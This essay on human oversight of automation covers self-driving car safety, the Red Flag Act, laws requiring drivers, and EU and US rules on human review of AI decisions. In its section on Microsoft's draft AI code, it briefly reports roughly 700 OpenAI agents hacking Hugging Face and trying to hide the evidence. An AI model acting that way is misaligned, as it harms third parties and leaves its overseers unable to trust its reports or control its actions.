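| Ford, 2016 | A taxi fleet without steering wheels or pedals in 2021 | Ford and its partners closed their self-driving company in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis on a large scale in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and gave up taxis in 2024 |
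| Waymo, 2018 | Enough cars within about two years for a million trips a day | More than half a million trips a week in November 2026 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

Google's forecast came true about three years late, and only for people in parts of one metropolitan area. Waymo has yet to reach the million trips a day it forecast, which is roughly fourteen times its current half a million a week. Economists could be too hopeful as well. Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that truck driving would soon be automated, but the company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver on Texas highways only in 2025, and nearly all trucks still have drivers.

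The forecasters had seen the cars work, but a car can drive well on some trips and still be years from being safe enough. By 2013 Google's cars had driven more than half a million miles without causing an accident, with a person ready to take over. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the project, estimated that without that person the car could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways before making a major mistake, a distance the average American drives in about four years. Memex reports that Thrun called the risk too high. The companies also needed investors, engineers and favourable laws, and predicting that driverless cars would arrive within a few years helped them get all three.

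### Supervising a car that mostly drives itself

Until the software was good enough to drive alone, somebody had to watch it. Google tested this arrangement around 2013 by letting its employees use cars that drove themselves on freeways. Cameras in the cars recorded people putting on make-up, playing with their phones and, in one case, sleeping. Because of this, Google stopped developing a system that would hand control back to the driver and decided to aim for one that needed no driver. Mindell took evidence of this kind as a reason to keep the person more involved.

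Uber relied on a *safety driver*, a person who sits in a self-driving vehicle and takes control if it makes a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement with each change, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but delayed its response for another second because Uber had programmed it to wait, to prevent braking at false alarms. The company had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

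So it was up to the safety driver to prevent the crash, but she was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one. Federal investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes this outcome well, though the driver had plainly neglected her only task.

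Ordinary owners do similar work in cars with partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Findings on how well they do it are mixed. In a 2019 study, Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT examined nearly 19,000 occasions on which Autopilot stopped driving in 21 Teslas, and concluded that drivers generally stayed alert enough to cope. But these drivers were early enthusiasts who knew that cameras were recording them. A later MIT study found that drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on than after they had taken back control.

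American regulators examined 956 reported Autopilot crashes and concluded in 2024 that Tesla had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. In more than half of the crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Many drivers were therefore not supervising Autopilot as its design required, but the regulators did not know how many miles drivers had covered safely, so their figures cannot be used to determine whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla had by then recalled 2 million American cars, as The Conversation reported, and sent them software with more warnings to pay attention.

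Five days after Herzberg's death, Walter Huang was killed when his Tesla hit a barrier in California while on Autopilot. Nunes then wrote in the Independent that human drivers would stay until manufacturers could guarantee perfect technology. No manufacturer has done so, but Waymo began driverless service anyway, and regulators allowed it because they required only that the risk be acceptable. The two deaths were also weak evidence for keeping a person at the wheel, since someone was at the wheel of both cars.

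### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 California let both companies charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software misjudged the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

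Cruise showed officials a video of the crash but failed to tell them clearly about the dragging. The state suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, and within days the company had stopped driverless rides everywhere. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise also admitted filing a false report.

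A human driver started that crash, and a person driving the Cruise car might also have hit the pedestrian, but would probably have known that she was under the car. Cruise's concealment probably damaged the company more than its software did. In 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said she thought society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Cruise's experience is consistent with her view that openness matters, but it is little evidence that society would accept a death if a company were open.

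### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

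The last row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. All the figures count crashes regardless of fault.

Waymo estimates human crash rates from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, since people fail to report about 32% of them to the police, while a driverless-car company must report every one. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

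The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so they do not show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new one. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, on which Waymo worked with the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. Waymo's injury figures may also be lower because its cars often travel empty and never have a driver to injure. That cannot account for much of the difference, because the fall in airbag deployments is just as large, and Waymo's airbags open whether or not anybody is inside.

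Waymo has an interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis of the years 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed the federal crash reports one by one, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, it had only 35% fewer crashes overall, and in Austin, where the sample was small, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

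The two analyses agree closely on injuries, so the result is hard to dismiss as company publicity, although the IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's record is not evidence that any other driverless car is safe. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads mapped in advance.

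### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo does not claim to have shown that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. According to InsideEVs, Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each fatal accident, so human drivers would have had only two or three fatal accidents over the distance Waymo has covered. By the rule of three, used earlier for airline crews, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was below that of human drivers.

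Waymo's cars had already been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and another vehicle then struck him. People seem to have caused both, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include them. With two fatal crashes on the record, the distance needed rises to about 630 million miles, provided there are no more. (The national figure is only a rough guide, since city streets and freeways carry different risks.)

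A smaller improvement would take far longer to prove. Suppose driverless cars had 20% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In 10 billion miles, human drivers would have about 100 fatal crashes and driverless cars about 80. Chance could easily move the driverless figure up or down by 18, and the top of that range, 98, is just below 100. So it would take around 10 billion miles to be reasonably sure of the difference.

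Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Simulations can miss what their designers did not think of, so this is supporting evidence at best. The fall in serious injuries is more persuasive, because most things that prevent serious crashes also prevent deadly ones.

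### Failures that the crash figures miss

Some of Waymo's worst mistakes injured nobody, so they hardly affect these statistics. In September 2025 one of its cars drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop signs out. Mawakana called this an "edge case", a rare situation at the limits of what the system can handle. But the school district in Austin counted about 20 similar violations that autumn, and reported more after Waymo updated the software. In December the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A recall of driverless cars usually means updating their software. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

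Freeways caused the most trouble. Waymo's engineers had aimed to drive on them since 2009, and the company began carrying passengers on them in November 2025. It paused the service in May 2026 because cars were entering closed construction zones. A June recall of nearly 3,900 cars described more than a dozen such incidents, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The cars were back on freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

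On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other cities too, but *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company kept testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two more recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

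These failures are consistent with the 82% figure, which covers only ordinary streets and counts only crashes. A car can be much safer than a human driver in the situations that cause most injuries and still respond incorrectly to a row of cones. Unlike a human driver's mistake, a software error can affect a whole fleet. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so if one illegally passes a school bus, the others may do the same until engineers correct the error. A good correction also improves every car at once, but the first fixes for school buses and construction zones did not work.

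### The people who help driverless cars

When a Waymo cannot interpret a scene, it can request *remote assistance*, in which a person at a distance advises a driverless vehicle without steering it continuously. The car might send its camera images with a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and the assistant picks an answer or suggests a path. The software still does the driving and can reject the advice.

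Early in 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of them worked in the Philippines. In 2023, Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars were getting help 2–4% of the time. Driverless cars also need people to map streets, clean the cars and fetch those that get stuck. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid delivery drivers to shut doors that passengers left open.

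A power cut across a large part of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed the weakness of the arrangement. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human assistant before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. However, so many cars sent requests at once that answers came late, and cars blocked intersections until the company suspended the service. The precaution had worked while the fleet was small and requests were few. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively by themselves, with less human involvement.

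Mindell and Nunes can fairly point out that people are still part of the system. But with 43 cars each, the assistants cannot supervise every car in real time, which is the oversight Nunes said he had found in every safety-critical system. An assistant is in the loop when a car stops and waits for an answer. For nearly all other decisions, nobody is in the loop or even watching. If any human help counts as involvement, the claim that automation never removes people is almost impossible to refute and gives little information about who is driving.

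Mindell's more specific predictions have been less accurate. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, which are much less controlled than the settings he had in mind, and many passengers have trusted a big, opaque corporation. There is now good evidence that removing human judgment from ordinary city driving can make it safer. His forecast about which kind of car would be most successful is holding up better, at least by numbers, since millions of people own cars that steer themselves under supervision, while Waymo has only a few thousand vehicles. But those owners have to monitor their cars, a job that people did badly in the Uber and the Teslas.

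## Laws that require a person in or near the vehicle

A law requiring a human presence can keep somebody in a self-driving car however capable the software is. The most famous such law is Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, now better known as the Red Flag Act, which required a crew of three for any self-propelled vehicle on the road. One of the three had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn people on horseback, signal the driver to stop and help horses past. The Act also limited speed to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Parliament passed it about twenty years before the first practical petrol car, and its supporters mostly wanted to help the owners of steam engines, though people often cite it as a foolish attempt to stop the car.

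### Who wanted the red flag law

The vehicles were traction engines, heavy steam machines that hauled loads and travelled from farm to farm to plough or thresh. An Act of 1861 let them travel at up to 10 miles an hour with a crew of two, but it also let the Home Secretary restrict them wherever they caused danger. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons in April 1865 that he had never banned the engines from a district. In several places, though, he had allowed them to travel only at night, usually from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning. Hansard also records that Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the Lords that such a rule would force him to give the engines up because getting one into a field in the dark was so hard.

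The 1865 bill removed the Home Secretary's power and introduced other measures in its place, including the third crew member and the lower speeds. Lord Carnarvon thought this would leave the public worse off, because the bill replaced a real safeguard with rules that nobody could enforce.

Speakers on both sides talked mainly about horses and narrow lanes. Grey said that engines had caused fatal accidents. Another member replied that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without one. The Earl of Caithness had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without frightening any horses, though he had "no doubt frightened many people". He still approved of sending a man ahead. Sir Baldwin Leighton said the law had to require this because otherwise the man would usually be chatting to the driver. MPs voted that the man should walk no more than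 60 yards in front, but the final Act required him to walk at least 60 yards in front.

The surviving arguments over the 1865 Act are about safety on one side and farmers' costs on the other, but the popular story is that rival industries lobbied for it. In a blog post for the Open University's law school, Kyprianou writes that the stagecoach and locomotive industries feared the car would replace them and worked to get strict laws like the 1865 Act. Nobody in 1865 could have been lobbying against the car. *The growth of motor traffic*, from Traffic in Towns, a British government report of 1963, says that Parliament passed the Locomotive Acts to protect the railways from steam coaches. Rivals had certainly obstructed steam coaches in the 1830s, and lobbying may leave no trace in a debate.

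### Enforcement and the end of the flag

Within twelve years the flag had few defenders. Colonel Chaplin, who introduced a reform bill in 1877, called it a useless precaution and said it frightened horses, according to Hansard. Another speaker mentioned a complaint that it had often become just "a coloured rag on a little stick". Chaplin's bill would have replaced it with a red band on the walker's hat, marked "Locomotive" in white letters. He relied on evidence from an 1873 parliamentary committee, but a critic pointed out that 12 of the committee's 15 witnesses had an interest in making or promoting the engines.

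The government dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the third man. According to Hansard, Colonel Beaumont told the Commons that the man was "simply useless" on most country roads and would probably ride on the engine anyway. The minister replied that it was almost impossible to predict when an engine would need him. Another member wanted to keep a "protecting angel walking on in front", because a man beside the engine would reach a plunging horse too late. The final Act required the man to walk at least 20 yards ahead but no longer required the flag, which had been compulsory across the country for only 13 years.

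The rest of the rule lasted until 1896, and by then the courts were applying it to vehicles that its authors had never imagined. They held that even a motor tricycle needed three attendants, one of them on foot in front, as Lord Harris told the Lords that April in Hansard. In January a policeman in Kent had stopped Walter Arnold, who was driving an imported Benz without a crew of three. IET's *The not quite so fast and the furious* describes his defence, which was that no such vehicle had existed in 1865. The magistrates rejected it. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* puts his fines at 8 shillings in all, with nearly £4 in costs. (It also has him driving at 8 miles an hour and the constable chasing him, presumably by bicycle, but Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* found nothing to corroborate either detail.)

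Foreign competition ended the rule for cars. The minister responsible complained that Britain was "greatly behind other countries" and that foreigners held the chief patents. He also told the Commons, wrongly, that the law still required a red flag, which Parliament had dropped 18 years earlier. Members also raised objections about livelihoods, though not very solemnly. According to Hansard, one Irish member passed on his cab driver's request that he not vote for "those blessed autos", and another feared for Irish horse breeders. From November 1896, vehicles under three tons needed no walker and could travel at up to 14 miles an hour, unless the authorities set a lower limit. Heavy engines still had to carry a crew.

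### Whether the law held back British motoring

Historians disagree about how much damage the law did. Some say it stifled the British motor industry until 1896. Others think it hardly mattered, and attribute the industry's slow start to cheap coal and good steam engines, which gave British engineers less reason to develop petrol ones. *The growth of motor traffic* argues that the Acts delayed the car by a few years.

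The law did little to hinder the use of traction engines. *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (Nicholson, 1982) finds that steam vehicles multiplied faster after the 1861 Act, because it gave them legal recognition and ended discriminatory tolls. In 1877 Colonel Chaplin reported that manufacturers had seen their fastest growth in the previous five years, when the flag was still compulsory. An engine could pull 40 tons, which would otherwise take 30 or 40 horses, so one more man's wages added little to the cost.

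The law held back light passenger vehicles much more, because a car carrying two people at walking pace behind a third had little practical use. In 1877 one MP was already hoping for light steam carriages that could do nine or ten miles an hour. The law cannot have delayed petrol cars very long, though, since the first one reached Britain in 1888 and investors had founded the Daimler Motor Company there by early 1896, before the repeal. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles. The law probably set the country back several years and let France take an early lead, but it did no obvious lasting harm.

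### California's driverless trucks

Current disputes are about whether the law should require a person inside the vehicle. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a trained human operator in self-driving vehicles of more than about 10,000 pounds, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. He argued that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had enough power to regulate these vehicles. The DMV still banned driverless trucks, so the vetoes did not allow them on the road.

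The DMV lifted that ban in April 2026. Under the new rules, companies must first test with a safety driver and cover 500,000 miles at each stage of certification, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*. So the law still requires a person, but only until the company has driven the required distance. That distance is long enough to expose common faults but far too short to measure the rate of fatal crashes, since Americans drive about 200 times as far for each one.

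The Teamsters, a union with 250,000 members in California, sued the DMV over the rules in August. Peter Finn, one of the union's leaders in the state, objects on safety grounds, citing Waymo's taxis, which have blocked emergency crews and stalled during San Francisco's power cut. He says self-driving vehicles cannot deal with the unexpected, and warns of 26,000 pounds "barreling down the highways at 65 miles per hour". He also calls driverless trucks "an existential threat to driving jobs". *The California Teamsters Union Is Suing The State Over Self-Driving Trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports the union's estimate that the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work. That is about three times the state's roughly 130,000 freight truck drivers, so the estimate must include many other workers.

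The lawsuit is about procedure rather than danger or jobs. State law requires a detailed economic study of any regulation whose costs or benefits exceed $50 million in a year. The union's lawyers say that this one would cost more than $280 million in its first year and that the DMV skipped the study. They want the court to cancel the rules until the DMV has done it. If the union wins, it will gain time, which helped the locomotive firemen a great deal, but the DMV could do the study and then adopt the same rules again.

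William Riggs, who studies self-driving vehicles at the University of San Francisco, rejects the union's complaint that the DMV rushed, because the agency spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions. He adds that human truck drivers fall asleep and drive distracted, and that automated fleets will need people for maintenance and logistics. Eyal Cohen, the head of Humble Robotics, doubts that driverless trucks will replace human drivers soon. His company's truck has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, so a law requiring a driver would rule out the design.

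The Teamsters' campaign goes beyond heavy trucks. Early in 2026 the union asked the state to suspend Waymo's permit after one of its taxis hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The Los Angeles Times article *California's Teamsters call for Waymo ban* reports that the child ran out from behind a large car and was not injured. Waymo said its car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before impact and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If the model is right, the crash is poor evidence for putting a driver back in the car. The union was also promoting a bill to require a human operator in self-driving delivery vehicles at all times. Unlike the DMV's rule for trucks, this requirement would not lapse once a company had shown good results.

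In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways unless a person is at the wheel. According to Kelety, the ban will last until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the faults behind its construction-zone incidents, so this requirement is also meant to be temporary.

### The Minneapolis ordinance

Waymo began testing in Minneapolis in November 2025, with a person in the front seat of every car. In September 2026, four city council members proposed making that arrangement permanent for driverless taxis. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that each car would have to carry a "safety monitor" who holds a driving licence, has immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and earns at least the minimum wage. The rule would start in October 2027. Waymo called it "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles".

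The council passed the ordinance by seven votes to six on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. An attempt to override the veto on 15 October also got seven votes, two short of the nine needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

The "safety monitor" ordinance was named Workers Drive Minneapolis. Its main sponsor, Robin Wonsley, said it was about public safety and protecting immigrant workers from automation. FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto* quotes her as saying that its "entire basis" was also how to protect workers. According to Mass Transit's *There’s one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*, she hoped to keep roughly 10,000 Uber and Lyft drivers and the driverless companies "on a level playing field". One driver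 told reporters that if Waymo came, drivers would get fewer trips and take longer to earn their money. Another, in Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, described helping drunk passengers home and carrying groceries for elderly ones, which a robotaxi can't do.

Wonsley openly stated two aims, but the ordinance's terms fit the livelihood objection better. As reported, it set a minimum wage for the monitor and required only an ordinary driving licence. A rule designed mainly for safety would have had to guard against automation complacency, which Uber had failed to do before Elaine Herzberg's death. It might have required special training, short shifts or a camera that checks where the monitor is looking.

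A monitor would be more useful after a car has stopped. Somebody in the driver's seat could move a taxi that was blocking a fire engine or stuck at a dark traffic light. The Teamsters and the Minneapolis sponsors mention these failures most. But a crew based nearby could do some of this work without riding in every vehicle, just as one could do some of the work of the second person on a freight train.

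In CBS News' *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles*, Waymo answers the safety objection by pointing to nearly 500 road deaths in Minnesota in 2024 and to support from groups for blind people and campaigners against drunk driving. The company did not comment on the argument about jobs, according to Infobae's *El Ayuntamiento de Minneapolis aprueba control humano obligatorio para taxis autónomos* (2026). Mayor Frey did. "We used to have elevator operators," he said in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). "We don't have them anymore." He also stressed the benefits for people with wheelchairs or service animals, whom drivers had refused to take, and for passengers who feared assault by a driver.

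The lift comparison supports a forecast that the drivers will eventually lose this work, but it doesn't show how they will then support themselves. In the parts of his letter to the council that FOX 9 quotes, Frey offered the drivers nothing. The railroads had offered pay and retraining to redundant firemen. A city could similarly charge a fee on driverless rides and pay it to drivers who lose income, without requiring anyone to sit in a car with nothing to do.

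### What a monitor would cost

Whether the rule amounted to a ban depends mostly on wages. A monitor's cost per mile is the hourly wage divided by the car's average speed, so a monitor earning $20 an hour in a car averaging 12 miles an hour adds about $1.67 a mile. The wages and speeds below are assumptions, and the figures leave out payroll taxes and time spent parked.

| Vehicle | Hourly wage | Average speed | Added cost per mile |
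|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi in city traffic | $20 | 12 mph | $1.67 |
| Taxi on faster suburban roads | $20 | 25 mph | $0.80 |
| Truck on a highway | $30 | 55 mph | $0.55 |

A four-mile ride in city traffic would take 20 minutes and cost $6.67 in wages for the monitor. Taxis also drive empty between passengers, and with one empty mile for every two paid ones, the wages come to $10 per ride. In San Francisco at the end of 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found average fares of about $19.70 for Waymo, $17.50 for Uber and $15.50 for Lyft. If Waymo passed the whole cost on, a typical ride would cost nearly $30, almost twice the Lyft fare. Critics of the ordinance made the same point less precisely in FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis*.

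Minneapolis's council voted in 2023 for minimum driver pay of $1.40 a mile plus 51 cents a minute with a passenger on board, according to the *Fair Drives, Safe Rides Ordinance Victory Joint Statement*. Minnesota later set the minimum at $1.28 a mile plus 31 cents a minute, which comes to $2.83 a mile at 12 miles an hour. The monitor would cost $2.50 per paid mile, including driving without a passenger, so Waymo would save 33 cents a mile on labour. But it would have to supply the car, which Uber and Lyft drivers pay for themselves.

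Waymo's description is fair on these assumptions. The company could legally have operated in Minneapolis but would have had little commercial reason to. Its absence might have suited the drivers, who would have kept their customers. If Waymo had come anyway, some drivers could have found work as monitors, perhaps at the minimum wage.

For trucks, the operator's wage matters less than the lost hours. The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry body, put the cost of running a truck at about $2.26 a mile in 2024, so 55 cents a mile would be about a quarter of that. Federal rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a long rest. If the same limit applied to a required operator, a truck that could otherwise run for most of the day would have to stop or carry a second person. A second crew member on a freight train costs far less in proportion, because the train may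 carry thousands of tons. This is one reason railroads have operated with two-person crews for decades, while Waymo treats a requirement for a single monitor as a ban.

### Boston, New York and Britain

Minneapolis seems to have been the first American city to pass such a rule, but Boston councillors had proposed a similar one in 2025. Their proposal would have required a human safety operator in every self-driving vehicle and a study of the effects before any company could start a commercial service.

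New York State lets companies test self-driving cars only with a licensed person on board. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxi services outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026. Rogelberg reports that union leaders in New York are still pushing to limit robotaxis. Their task is easier than that of the Minneapolis drivers, who needed nine votes to create a rule, because New York's rule stays in force until someone gets the votes to change it.

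British law once required three people in or near a vehicle, but under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 some self-driving journeys will not require any. The Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Some will carry a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over when the car signals but whom the courts cannot punish for how the car drives itself. Others will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will be responsible for overseeing the trip. The government plans to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

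The Act addresses the accountability objection without requiring anyone behind the wheel. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and individual managers can go to prison for it. This offence is meant to deter conduct like Cruise's incomplete account of its San Francisco crash.

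## Rules that require a human in the loop of AI decisions

Under Britain's new law, a company can be legally responsible for a self-driving car with nobody behind the wheel. But when AI helps decide who gets a loan, a benefit or a medical treatment, lawmakers have mostly required a person to take part in the decision, or at least to be able to overrule it.

### Article 22 of the EU's data protection law

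Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A refused loan would usually count. Fully automated decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

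The idea of requiring a human in automated decisions is much older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing judgments of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and the EU adopted a broader rule in 1995.

European data protection authorities say that a company can't escape Article 22 by paying someone just to click "approve", because such a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides on the loan.

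Some governments now want a looser rule. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most important decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. Limits remain tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The European Parliament was still working on the data protection proposals in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

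### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with enough training and authority.

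Most of Article 14 puts a human on the loop, but it is stricter about identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed it by at least 16 months. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an official EU announcement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force.

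### California's law on insurance denials

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect in January 2025. A health insurer may use AI to help review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. The clinician must consider the patient's own history and their doctor's recommendation. Software can still approve treatment, so the law slows refusals without delaying care the insurer is willing to pay for.

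The law does not say how long the clinician must spend on a case. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than twelve years of full-time work for one doctor. Cigna replied that this was a simple check on payments for treatment that patients had already received. The software only matched diagnoses with approved tests, so the case is weak evidence about AI, but it shows how little review a required signature can involve.

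### Microsoft's draft code

Companies are also writing rules for their own models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that in September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct under which its AI must never resist correction or shutdown. A model that cannot finish a task without breaking the code must fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Microsoft ranks control above autonomy and says it will build safe and useful AI "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*.

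These provisions keep people on the loop without requiring anyone to approve each action. They also address the danger that the machine might obstruct its overseer, which the laws above hardly consider. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, pointed to a July incident in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide the evidence.

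A model that accepts shutdown is safer only if somebody notices the problem in time. The code is also a company policy, which Microsoft can change. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft was not yet using the code in training when it was released, and planned to revise it by the end of the year and apply it to models from 2027.

### Green's review of 41 policies

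All of these rules assume that a person can tell when the machine is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world and argued that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption.

Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Green objects that these restrictions miss most of the controversial cases, where a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. They also give agencies a reason to add a person who does nothing. A right to human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and can wait.

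Another fourteen require that officials keep their discretion to overrule the algorithm. Green argues that people often use this discretion badly. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, they often do so to jail people the algorithm would have released. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Jailing more people is not necessarily a mistake, since a judge may have good reasons to weigh things the score leaves out, but the racial gap is much harder to defend.

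The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the person can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and considers other evidence. In several experiments, explaining an algorithm's advice made people trust that advice more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

Green's second criticism is that human oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to do so.

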